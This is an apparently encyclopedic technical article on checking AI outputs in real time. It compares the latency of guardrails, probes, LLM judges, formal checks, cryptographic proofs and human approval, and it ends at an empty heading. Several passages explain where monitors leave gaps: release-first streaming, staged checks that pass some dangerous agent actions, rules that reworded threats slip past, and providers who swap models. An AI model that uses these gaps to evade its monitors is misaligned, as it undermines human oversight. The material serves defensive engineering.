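# Asynchronous verification of AI outputs in real-time applications

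## What it means to check AI outputs asynchronously

Output verification is any check, by software or a person, of what an AI system has produced. The output may be a paragraph of text, a spoken sentence, a command to another program or an order to buy shares, and the check returns a verdict of pass, fail or uncertain. Verification is asynchronous when it runs separately from the generation of the output and returns its verdict later. The delay matters little when nobody needs the output yet, but it is awkward in real-time applications, where a person or another machine is waiting to use the output while the check runs.

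An assistant might write an answer in four seconds, and a checker might need two more to judge it. The simplest approach is to hold the whole answer until the check finishes, which leaves the user looking at an empty screen for six seconds. But assistants commonly send text to the screen as they write it, which lets the application check the answer in parts. For example, the answer could be divided into four equal parts, each taking one second to write and half a second to check.

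Under a blocking check, the model writes the first part of its output and stops. Half a second later, the part passes and appears on the screen, and the model can start on the second. Under an overlapped check, the model writes the second part into a hidden buffer while the checker judges the first. Both are forms of gating, which means withholding an output from its user or recipient until it passes. A release-first check withholds nothing, so the text appears as the model writes it and each verdict arrives half a second later.

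| Arrangement | Part 1 fully on screen | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Last verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer held | 6.0 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Blocking check | 1.5 s | 3.0 s | 4.5 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Overlapped check | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 3.5 s | 4.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Release-first check | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 4.0 s | 4.5 s |

Suppose the third part contains something harmful. With a blocking or an overlapped check, the user sees two parts and then a refusal or an error. With a release-first check, the failing verdict arrives at 3.5 seconds, when all of the third part and half of the fourth are already on the screen. The exposure is the amount of output delivered by the time the verdict arrives. The application can then only attempt a retraction, removing or correcting text that the user may have read, copied or acted on.

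NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes a single true-or-false setting that controls whether users receive text before or after it is checked. The setting is part of the company's guardrail software, which checks what goes into or comes out of a model. It is on by default, so the user receives each chunk of text before the check runs. A violation ends the stream with an error message, but the user keeps the text already received. With the setting off, the user never sees blocked text, but the first words arrive later.

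### The dilemma

Making a check asynchronous lets the program do other work while the check runs, but it doesn't make the check faster. The application must still either wait for the result before showing the answer, which brings back the delay, or show the user an unchecked answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the same choice, noting that violating content may briefly appear before the guardrails react if the user doesn't wait for full validation. By default, OpenAI's toolkit waits for the check to finish, while NVIDIA's releases the answer without waiting.

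Overlapping softens the dilemma by using time that the model needs for writing anyway. The user still has to wait for the check on the first part, since nothing is on the screen yet, and for the check on the last part, since the model has nothing left to write. Overlapping also works only if the checker keeps pace. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a paper on moderating streamed text, measures this by dividing the checker's time per decision by the generator's time per token. The checker keeps up if the ratio is below one. The same small checker had a ratio of 0.616 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.061 with a slower 70-billion-parameter one, so whether a checker is fast enough depends on the model it follows. Some checks need the finished answer, and for them the only options are the six-second wait or release-first.

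### Streaming, first tokens and slow tails

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Streaming means sending each token to the user as soon as the model produces it. How fast the application feels to the user then depends heavily on the time to first token, which is the time from the request until the first token appears.

Definitions of time to first token differ. *LLM Inference Under Bursty Workload Distribution* (2026) measures up to the moment the model generates the first token, while *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* (2026) measures until the user receives one. The difference is mostly network delay in an ordinary stream, but it can be most of the wait in a gated one. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (2025) therefore calls the second measure time to first visible token, and it is the relevant one when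 an application holds text back. NVIDIA's software, for example, gathers 200 tokens by default before it runs a check. A model writing 50 tokens a second takes four seconds to fill that chunk, and with gating on, the user sees nothing during that time, however quickly the model generated the first token.

After the first words appear, the reader's pace also matters. *TokenFlow* (2025) models a reader who starts at the first token and reads at a fixed speed, and it penalises the initial wait and any later moment when the reader runs out of text. A checked stream can therefore arrive in chunks and still feel smooth, provided each chunk arrives before the reader finishes the previous one.

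Average latency understates how long the slowest requests take. Tail latency measures that delay, usually at the 95th or 99th percentile. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), a language model judging an AI agent's actions averaged 15.3 seconds per verdict but took 28.3 seconds at the 95th percentile. A median can be even more misleading. In *BACGUARD*, Ndebugre (2026) built a gatekeeper for web applications that settles most requests with a database lookup and passes up to 12% of them to a language model. The median decision took about one millisecond, while a version that consulted a model on every request had a median of 1.39 seconds. At that 12% rate, more than one request in ten would therefore take about a thousand times longer than the one-millisecond median.

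Most applications run several checks, and the total delay depends on whether they run in series or in parallel. Checks of 0.2, 0.5 and 2 seconds take 2.7 seconds in series, but in parallel the user waits only 2 seconds, for the slowest one. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration for Multimodal Document Generation in Payments Dispute Defense* (2026) describes a serial pipeline in which a draft went through separate privacy and moderation services. Each extra call made the slowest responses slower, and a draft that failed a check needed a manual review or had to be replaced, which took longer still. *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) describes a system for images that tests all the conditions of a safety rule in parallel, so a more complicated rule hardly lengthens the check. The system's stages still run in series, however, and take between 8.6 and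 11.6 seconds per image in total.

NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* recommends parallel checks when the checks are independent and spend their time waiting on outside services. It advises running checks in sequence when one of them alters the text, because in parallel the result would depend on which finished first. If an answer must wait for every check, each added check also makes a delay more likely. *The Tail at Scale* (Dean and Barroso, 2013) gives the example of a server that usually responds in 10 milliseconds but takes a second 1% of the time. A request that needs 100 such servers in parallel will take more than a second 63% of the time. Similarly, if five independent checks are each slow 5% of the time, about 23% of answers will be delayed by at least one of them.

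### Four things a check can establish

A pass means only that the output passed that particular check, and checks ask quite different questions.

Most of the guardrails above check whether an output is safe or within policy. A policy can also rule out harmless content. In NVIDIA's example of a customer-service assistant, one check looks for violence, malware and other harmful content, and a second blocks a request for a joke about quantum gravity because it has nothing to do with the shop.

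A polite and harmless answer can still be wrong. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes an Amazon cloud service that tests answers against a company's written rules. The service first turns the rule document into formal logic. When an answer comes in, a language model translates it into the same logical variables, and the service checks whether it contradicts the rules. The result can be valid, invalid or, if the translation is ambiguous, something in between. The guarantee covers only what the variables represent. If the rules have no variable for whether a doctor's note is genuine, a student's claim to a late deadline based on a fake note may come out valid. The service does not support streaming, so it is also one of the checks that need the complete answer.

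Permission concerns actions more than words. An AI agent, a system that uses tools such as databases, email or payment services, may propose a sensible action that it has no authority to take. In Ndebugre's example, someone uses a valid login to request the contents of a book that belongs to another user, Alice. The request is well formed, and only the ownership record reveals the problem. AWS puts this kind of check at the gateway between agents and their tools and evaluates every request before allowing access to the tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a check made by a person. The agent's run pauses before a cancellation or an edit, the application can store the paused run, and it resumes when somebody approves or rejects the action. In *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026), agents start some tool calls early and correct mistakes afterwards, but calls to sensitive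 tools wait until the system has confirmed their arguments against the user's full request.

The last question is whether the stated model produced the output. A customer who pays for a named model over the internet sees only text. According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a provider could save money by switching to a smaller model at busy times, using a copy with lower numerical precision, skipping layers, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. There is some evidence for this concern. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the original model.

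*One Token Is Enough* sends probe questions and compares the distribution of answers, which tests the service in general but does not verify individual replies. *FlashProve-Next* instead aims to attach to each response a proof that anyone can verify on an ordinary computer. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents by tying each output to evidence that the declared agent produced it, since operators could otherwise forge or replace outputs. None of these methods checks whether an output is good, so a wrong answer can still carry a valid proof of origin.

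An output can easily pass on some of these questions and fail on others. For example, an agent's order to sell 500 shares may be inoffensive, correctly calculated and provably produced by the advertised model, but still concern an account that belongs to someone else.

### Two meanings of "asynchronous"

Papers on this subject use "asynchronous" for opposite arrangements. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls its overlapped check asynchronous because the checker works while the model writes the next sentence, though the user sees only sentences that have passed. *FreoStream* (2026) also uses the word for a check that runs in parallel, but there it is a slower second check that runs alongside a fast first one and can overrule its alarms.

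Cloud providers use "asynchronous" to mean that text is released before it has been checked. In the asynchronous mode described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, users receive text immediately and may see inappropriate content until the scan catches up. AWS calls the mode that holds text back synchronous. Microsoft's *Content streaming* uses "Asynchronous Filter" in the same way, as did *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service* (Zarfati, 2023), which introduced the feature.

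Both uses of "asynchronous" are legitimate, because in both the check runs separately from generation. But the claim that asynchronous checking is safe may be true of Yu and colleagues' design and false of a cloud filter's asynchronous mode, while the claim that it adds no delay may be true only of the cloud filter. Judging either claim requires finding out whether any text reaches the user before it has been checked, which the word "asynchronous" doesn't specify.

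### How soon is "real time"?

An application is real-time to the extent that someone or something uses its output as soon as it exists. There is no fixed limit in seconds. The interval that matters for verification is the time between when the output is ready and when it is used.

A chat application has a little time to check text before the user reaches it. People start reading at once, but a model often writes faster than they read, so a verdict on the fourth paragraph may arrive while the reader is still on the second. Speech allows almost no time for this, because the listener hears each word as it is spoken, and an application cannot take back a spoken sentence the way it can clear one from a screen. Waiting is also more noticeable in speech. *Asynchronous Reasoning* (2025) defines delay for a talking assistant as the total time in which the user hears nothing because the model has not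 yet produced the words.

With a market order, use begins when the order reaches the market. If the order executes before the verdict arrives, it can't be cancelled, and the firm has to make a second trade at the current price to reverse it. Some trading is slower, though. The trading agent that Grigor and colleagues built makes portfolio decisions periodically, which leaves time to produce a proof for each one.

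If a model finishes an overnight report at two in the morning and the analyst opens it at eight, the application can hold the report for a check of two seconds or two hours without delaying anyone. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) allows a check only a small fraction of the host application's own processing time, and so sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. The image check that takes around ten seconds would take about 100 times longer than that target allows, but it would suit the overnight report.

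## How long different checks take

Check latency is the time between submitting an output to a check and receiving the verdict. It ranges from under a millisecond for a simple rule to several minutes for a cryptographic proof. The measurements below come from different machines and tasks, so small differences between them mean little, but many differ by a factor of a thousand or more.

### Rules and pattern matching

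A fixed rule checks whether text or a proposed action matches something written in advance, such as a list of banned words, the format of a card number or a table of who may open which file. Ndebugre's gatekeeper resolves most requests this way in about a millisecond.

Rules can also cover sequences of actions, such as forbidding an agent to send a payment before somebody has approved it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes three monitors that sit between an agent's planner and its tools. Two of them need only a constant-time lookup per event, so they take no longer on the agent's thousandth action than on its first. Rules are fast because they involve little interpretation, which is also why a reworded threat or a disguised command can get past them.

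### Classifiers and probes

A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. It gives the text a score, which the application compares with a threshold. The check in Yu and colleagues' SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds.

A probe is usually much smaller, because it reuses work that the main model has already done. Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes with 12.6 million parameters monitored a model with 8 billion. The probes ran in under a millisecond, while generation typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds. Copying the activations out of the model also takes little time. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found no measurable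 delay from this step when the model handled one request at a time, while one pass through the model took about 26 milliseconds.

Small delays add up if the check runs on every token. *ADTGuard* (2026) adds about 2.3 milliseconds per token to Qwen3-8B on NVIDIA A800 processors, or roughly 2.4 seconds over an answer of 1,024 tokens. A reader of streamed text would probably not notice, because the delay is spread across the whole answer. *Undercurrent* (2026) gives the delay per generation step as approximately m × (c + p) when the model has to wait for a probe. Here m is the number of places the probe inspects, c is the time to copy the activations from one place, and p is the time to score them. If copying takes 0.1 milliseconds and scoring takes 0.9, a probe on four layers adds 4 milliseconds per token. The software can also set a time limit. If a probe exceeds it, the application either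 continues without a verdict (failing open) or stops the answer (failing closed).

Only someone who runs the model can attach a probe to it. Customers of a hosted model need a separate checker, which takes up additional memory. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a small model with probes used 6.5 to 7 gigabytes of memory, while the same model with a separate 8-billion-parameter guard model used 22.8 gigabytes.

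### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that takes the output and a set of written criteria, then generates a verdict, sometimes with an explanation. It reads the output quickly because it processes many tokens at once, but it writes one token at a time, so most of the delay depends on how much it writes before the verdict.

*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) timed two judges on NVIDIA H20 processors. Each ran after a model that took 4.91 seconds to generate its output. One judge, gpt-oss-120b, wrote out its reasoning first and added 1.42 seconds. The other, GLM-4.5V, added 0.14 seconds but used four extra processors. Judging an agent's actions can take much longer, and took 15.3 seconds on average in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*.

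Small verifiers can be much faster than judges. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two at picking the best of 16 candidate solutions to a mathematics problem. A judge that generated text took about 130 seconds, while a small verifier that used the model's activations took 0.006 seconds, about 20,000 times faster. However, the small verifier needed training on problems with known answers, whereas anyone can give a judge new criteria by rewriting its instructions.

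### Checks that search for sources

A judge without access to sources can rely only on what it learned in training. A citation checker searches bibliographic databases for a record that matches the reference's title, authors, venue and year, then labels the reference valid, invalid or uncertain.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 2,526 references, some real and some with invented or altered details. The table gives the paper's timings per reference for five of the checkers. The first three answer from memory, and the last two can make up to five lookups.

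| Checker | Median | 90th percentile | Estimated cost per 1,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 s | 1.47 s | $0.38 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.00 s | 2.73 s | $1.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.09 s | 29.89 s | $0.51 |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | 9.22 s | 19.32 s | $5.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a lookup tool | 9.59 s | 14.06 s | $13.25 |

DeepSeek-R1 is slow because it reasons at length before answering. The cost estimates for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are lower bounds because they leave out reasoning tokens.

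Kim and colleagues timed each check from when they sent the request, so the timings include queueing at the provider and automatic retries. The software waits before retrying a failed request, and these waits, rather than the difficulty of the references, account for most of the 90th-percentile figure. The researchers therefore treat the median as the main result. A user would still have to wait through the retries, though. In a paper with 50 references, about five would take 19 seconds or longer with GPT-5.1 and its databases, so checking all 50 in parallel would take at least that long.

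With the databases, which take extra time, GPT-5.1 caught 96.7% of the bad references instead of 83.7%, but it also wrongly flagged 47.8% of real references instead of 41.1%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, though no single database covers everything. A simpler check only tested whether a reference's DOI, the permanent identifier of a publication, led anywhere. It averaged 0.99 seconds and wrongly flagged only 4.3% of real references, but it caught just 21.8% of bad ones. None of these checkers tests whether the cited work supports the sentence that cites it, which would require reading the work.

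### Formal checks and Interwhen

A formal check, like the AWS service described earlier, calculates whether an output satisfies rules written as logic or code. The image checker from *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* takes around ten seconds per image.

Interwhen, an open-source library from Microsoft Research, applies this kind of check while a model is still reasoning. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) split the work into a part done once in advance and a part done during each answer. In advance, a language model extracts the rules from a written policy and writes a small program to test each one. *Introducing Interwhen*, by Lara and Sharma, gives the example of a shop whose policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method. The program for that rule tests whether the payment method proposed for the refund matches the one used for the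 order. For stronger guarantees, the language model can write the rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and prove that each program agrees with its rule. A person then needs to review only the formal statement of the rules.

While the model answers, the system looks for natural breaks in the reasoning, such as a blank line, the words "But wait" or a tool call. At a break, it starts a second copy of the model from the same point and prompts it to list the values the programs need. In a maze problem, for instance, these are the moves made so far. If the values are already in a structured tool call, the system reads them directly. Each program then returns true or false, or unknown if the partial answer doesn't yet contain enough information.

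The original model keeps writing during a check, so a check that passes adds almost no delay. If the check fails, the system discards everything written since the check began, adds an explanation of the error and lets the model continue from there. After five failed corrections, the system gives no solution. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and a check takes two seconds, a failed check wastes 100 tokens and delays the answer by at least two seconds. Tool calls that change something, such as issuing a refund, have to wait for the result of the check.

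Bhat and colleagues report that Interwhen raised Qwen3-30B's task completion rate from 32% to 87% on a set of telecom customer-service tasks. Interwhen's weak point is the extraction step. If the second copy of the model reports the wrong payment method, the program will run its check on that incorrect information.

### Proving which model produced an output

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model computed an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to those weights. The checker then receives the commitment, prompt, answer and proof, and accepts or rejects the proof.

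Producing the proof is slow because the provider must account for every step of the computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover must redo the model's arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, which AI chips handle poorly. The prover must also commit to the intermediate values, which take up far more space than the model itself. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof for 4,096 tokens involved about 117 billion committed values.

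Checking is fast because the verifier can test an enormous sum without adding it up. Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum. A method called sumcheck starts from a claim of the form

v = Σ g(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

where g is a polynomial of low degree and the sum runs over every way of setting the n variables to 0 or 1, which gives 2ⁿ terms. The two sides then proceed in rounds:

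1. The prover adds up the terms over every variable except x₁ and sends the result, a polynomial g₁ in that one variable.
2. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = v and picks a random number r.
3. The prover must now justify the value g₁(r), which is a sum with half as many terms, and the process repeats with x₂.

After n rounds only one value of g remains, and the verifier tests it against the commitment. If the claim was false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial in some round to keep the sums consistent. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at at most d points, and Solberg draws the random numbers from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. For a sum of about a billion terms, n is 30. The prover works through a billion terms, then half a billion, and so on, while the verifier checks 30 short rounds.

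Solberg needed 92.5 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU to prove Qwen2.5-32B's computation of a 4,096-token sequence. Checking the proof took 18.8 seconds on a single CPU core, without the model's weights. The proof took about 50 times as long as the original computation, which took 1.86 seconds. That ratio is high partly because the model generated only 16 of the tokens and read the rest as a prompt. Generation takes 37.4 milliseconds per token, whereas proving time depends almost entirely on the total length. If the model generated 1,000 of the tokens, the computation would take about 38 seconds and the proof roughly two and a half times as long.

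Other systems also take minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for zkLLM, an older prover, to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, and 2.36 seconds to check it. According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve takes 223 seconds on an H100 processor to prove a batch of 24 prompts for a much larger model. Per parameter and token, FlashProve takes 40 to 64 times less time than zkLLM, though part of that gain comes from newer hardware.

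An exact proof also restricts what the provider can run. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose results vary slightly with the hardware and with how the software groups requests. Solberg therefore proves the computation of a whole-number version of the model. A provider that wants such proofs has to serve that version, whose first choice of next token matches the original's only 86.3% of the time in one test.

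*FlashProve-Next* leaves the original model in place and proves only random samples of its computation, in the background after the reply has gone out. If half of the computation were wrong, ten samples would all miss the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. The system uses at least 153, partly because a dishonest provider could keep retrying until the samples missed. By default, its guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation is bad, so a provider that cheated on slightly less than half could go undetected. Proofs are still slow even with sampling. Proving one reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller than Solberg's, took 450 seconds.

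### Re-running the computation and trusting the hardware

Someone who has the model's weights can check an answer by running the model again and comparing the results with the provider's, allowing for small floating-point differences. This is much faster than generating the answer, because the checker already has the text and can process all of it at once. On Solberg's hardware, standard serving software processes 4,096 tokens in 0.46 seconds, about 200 times faster than the proof.

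A verifier can also check only part of the computation. In the lighter method of *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds. It then reveals the values along one path through the network, and the verifier checks them in 12.44 milliseconds. The method does not provide the cryptographic guarantee and instead relies, roughly, on the assumption that the inspected values would look different if the provider had cheated.

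Re-running is of little use to the customer of a closed model. *FlashProve-Next* points out that the customer has neither the weights nor any hidden instructions, and often lacks the random seed used to choose the words. An outside auditor could hold this information, but then the customer has to trust the auditor.

With hardware attestation, a protected part of the processor signs a statement about which code it ran, and the customer checks the signature. This requires neither a proof nor a second run. Xia and colleagues describe the approach as fast but don't say how long it takes. The customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and the provider must use chips that support the feature. For a closed model in a live application, attestation is probably the only one of the three checks that could finish before the user sees the answer. Full proofs are better suited to audits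 and disputes, where a delay of several minutes hardly matters.

### Human review

A human reviewer sees an output or a proposed action, with whatever context the application provides, and approves or rejects it. Human review has no typical latency because the delay includes the time until somebody looks at the request. An attentive user may answer in seconds, while a request sent overnight may wait until morning.

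A slower check can be less reliable than a faster one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks for permission before it runs commands. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been less cautious because they were not working on their own projects, but ordinary users of Claude Code also approve 97% of requests. The result concerns frequent, routine approvals, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

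### Staged checking

An application can avoid running its slowest check on everything. In staged checking, a cheap first check examines every output and passes only the suspicious ones to a slower second check. If the first check takes d₁, the second takes d₂ and the first flags a share f of outputs, then

average delay = d₁ + f × d₂

If the first check takes 50 milliseconds and flags 2% of outputs for a second check that takes 3 seconds, the average delay is 50 + 0.02 × 3,000 = 110 milliseconds. However, 98% of users wait 50 milliseconds and the other 2% wait 3.05 seconds. The delay at the 95th percentile is 50 milliseconds, so an application that monitors only that figure would miss the slow cases. If the first check flagged 10% of outputs, the average delay would rise to 350 milliseconds.

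Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that works in stages. Fixed rules first let through harmless actions, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project. A language model judges most other actions before they run. It first answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model looks again and reasons before deciding.

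On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%. If the second check takes three seconds, as in the example, flagging 8.5% of actions would add 255 milliseconds to the average delay. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, though the test set had only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, so 17% is about nine actions. The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it cannot catch what the first missed, and it sometimes clears a dangerous one.

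The first stage can use even less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a defence against attempts to trick Claude into giving dangerous help. A probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The full system refused 0.05% of production traffic.

The table below brings together the latencies of the individual checks.

| Check | Typical latency | What it can establish |
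|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule or lookup | About 1 ms locally, about 1 s through an outside service | Whether the output breaks a rule written in advance |
| Probe on activations | Under 1 ms to a few ms per token | Whether the model's internal state resembles known bad cases |
| Small classifier | Tens of milliseconds | Whether the text probably belongs to a category such as harmful content |
| Language model as judge | 0.1 to 20 s | Whether the output appears to meet written criteria |
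| Citation check with search | 6 to 10 s at the median, up to 19 s at the 90th percentile | Whether a cited work exists and its details are right |
| Formal check | Around 10 s for images, almost no added delay when overlapped with reasoning | Whether the extracted facts satisfy the formal rules |
| Cryptographic proof | Minutes to produce, milliseconds to under a minute to check | Whether the committed model produced the output |
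| Re-running the model | About 12 ms for a spot check, 0.5 s for 4,096 tokens | Whether the output is consistent with the stated model |
| Hardware attestation | Fast, but without a published figure here | Whether the stated code ran, if the chip maker is trustworthy |
| Human review | Seconds to hours, depending on who is available | Whether a person accepts the output or action |

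## Holding a streamed answer until it has been checked

The quicker checks in the table above can run while a model is still writing, so an application can hold each piece of an answer briefly instead of holding the whole answer until the end. This is the overlapped check from the earlier four-part example, and Yu and colleagues built SentGuard to work this way. For this method to work, the checker has to keep up with the model and judge an answer before it is finished.

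### The waiting buffer

The model writes into a buffer, a piece of memory that the user can't see. With a three-sentence answer, the steps are:

1. The model writes the first sentence into the buffer.
2. At the end of the sentence, the software sends it to SentGuard along with the user's question. Meanwhile, the model writes the second sentence, also into the buffer.
3. If the first sentence passes, it appears on the screen.
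4. When the second sentence is complete, the software sends the question and both sentences, so that the checker can judge the new one in context. The model writes the third.
5. After the third sentence the model has nothing left to write, and the user waits for one last check.

If a sentence fails the check, the application can stop the model, show a refusal or make the model continue under tighter instructions. The user has seen only the sentences that passed.

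SentGuard is a small language model with 4 billion parameters. It writes its verdict (safe, uncertain or unsafe) before its supporting evidence, so the application can act without waiting for the explanation. Its "sentences" are often shorter than real ones because the software splits the text at every comma, full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. It also splits at decimal points, so "take 2.5 milligrams" becomes two pieces.

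The checker needs the earlier text because a piece that is harmless on its own can complete something forbidden. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, studies a simple filter that blocks an answer once two listed patterns have both appeared in it. The filter must decide before releasing the piece that completes the pair, because the application can't recall text it has sent. Keeping only the last few words of the previous piece isn't enough, because a pattern can begin in one piece and end many pieces later.

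### How much delay the buffer adds

Yu and colleagues give formulas for the total time under three arrangements. An answer has N tokens in M pieces, the model writes v tokens per second, and each check takes D seconds. Writing the answer takes N/v seconds, and the totals are:

- one check at the end: N/v + D
- blocking check: N/v + M × D
- overlapped check: N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

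The term (N/M)/v is the time the model takes to write one piece, so Δ is the time a check still needs when the model finishes the next piece, or zero if the check finishes first. The D at the end of the third formula is the time the last check takes.

The average answer in their tests had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and a check took 36 milliseconds. The added delays were:

| Writing speed | One check at the end | Blocking check | Overlapped check |
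|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 160 tokens per second | 36 ms | 576 ms | 36 ms |
| 320 tokens per second | 36 ms | 576 ms | 102.5 ms |

At 160 tokens per second, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write a piece, which is enough time for a 36-millisecond check. At 320 tokens per second it takes 31.25 milliseconds, so each check overruns by 4.75. (Fifteen overruns and a final check should add 107 milliseconds by the formula. The published 102.5 corresponds to fourteen overruns.)

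The single check at the end adds as little delay as the overlapped check, but the user sees nothing until the check finishes. At 40 tokens per second, the first words would appear after about 4 seconds, compared with 0.29 seconds for the overlapped check.

These figures are estimates from replaying stored answers as if a model were writing them, not from a live service. The researchers used the average length of a piece and the average time of a check, but real pieces vary in length. At 160 tokens per second, a three-token piece takes only 19 milliseconds to write, so the check on the piece before it would still be running. A checker on another server would also add network delay and queueing. At an ordinary speed of 40 tokens per second, a ten-token piece takes 250 milliseconds to write, so these delays could make the check almost seven times as long before it held up the text.

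### When a check takes two seconds

A slower check gives a very different result. Suppose each check takes two seconds, about as long as GPT-5.1 took to judge a reference from memory. The model writes the same 160 tokens at 40 tokens per second, so it finishes a piece every quarter of a second and the whole answer in four seconds.

| Arrangement | First text appears | Last text appears | Added delay |
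|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 6 s | 6 s | 2 s |
| Blocking check | 2.25 s | 36 s | 32 s |
| Overlapped, one check at a time | 2.25 s | 32.25 s | 28.25 s |
| Overlapped, several checks at once | 2.25 s | 6 s | 2 s |

Running one check at a time while the model keeps generating saves less than four seconds compared with blocking. Each check takes two seconds, but the model generates the next piece in a quarter of a second, so the overlap saves only a quarter of a second per check. The model soon finishes the answer, and the remaining pieces wait in a queue for the checker.

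Running several checks at once removes the queue. Each check starts as soon as its piece is complete, so the last one starts at four seconds and ends at six. A new check starts every quarter of a second and takes two seconds, so up to eight run at the same time, and the application needs enough computing capacity for all of them. It must also release the pieces in order, even if the check on a later piece finishes first.

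Checking in pieces also increases the total work. If the checker rereads a 160-token answer from the beginning after every 10 tokens, it reads 1,360 tokens in total, instead of the 160 it would read in a single check at the end.

Longer pieces reduce the number of checkers needed. If the application splits the answer into two pieces of 80 tokens, each takes two seconds to write, the same time as a check, so one checker can keep up. The full answer is on the screen after six seconds, but the first text appears after four seconds instead of 2.25.

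### Keeping pace with the model

Overlapping hides a check's delay only if the ratio of check time to writing time, introduced earlier, is at most one. *Predict, Don't React* calculates the ratio per token because its checker, StreamGuard, gives a verdict on every token. For a checker that works in pieces, the writing time is the time taken to write a whole piece. SentGuard's ratio is 0.58 at 160 tokens per second and 1.15 at 320, while the two-second check has a ratio of 8. When the ratio is above one, every further piece adds to the delay unless the application runs more checks at once.

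The StreamGuard models range from 0.3 to 8 billion parameters and take between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per verdict on NVIDIA H100 processors. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generates a token every 9.8 milliseconds on the same hardware, so the largest checker's ratio of verdict time to token time is 0.969. It keeps up on average, but with almost no margin for delays. If an application held each token for a checker with a ratio above one, the text would appear at the checker's speed instead of the model's.

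The ratio also measures exposure in an application that doesn't hold the text. If r is the time per verdict and g the time per token, the number of further tokens that reach the user before the verdict is roughly

extra tokens = max(0, ⌈r/g⌉ − 1)

where the brackets mean rounding up. A ratio of 0.969 gives no extra tokens and a ratio of 3.4 gives three. The token that triggered the alarm isn't included in this count.

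A checker keeps up more easily if it doesn't reprocess the whole answer at each check. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2025) describes two versions of a safety checker. Qwen3Guard-Gen checks a finished answer, while Qwen3Guard-Stream checks each token as it arrives and reuses its work on the earlier ones. When the researchers ran Qwen3Guard-Gen on the growing answer every 32 tokens, its processing time rose much faster with length than Qwen3Guard-Stream's did.

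Frost found the same effect with his rule-based filter. On a text of 16,384 characters arriving 64 at a time, the filter took 30.2 milliseconds in total when it saved its progress through each pattern, and 96.6 milliseconds when ordinary pattern-matching software rescanned everything. With pieces of 512 characters, rescanning was faster (12.4 milliseconds against 29.4) because it required far fewer rescans.

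Another solution is to put the checker inside the model that writes the answer. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, does this with a small add-on that reads the model's activations, much like the probes described earlier. The add-on increased the time to first token by at most 3.56% and the time for each later token by at most 3.07%. To reduce computation, it can score only every tenth token, so a token waits for at most nine more before the next score.

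### Reading time as spare time

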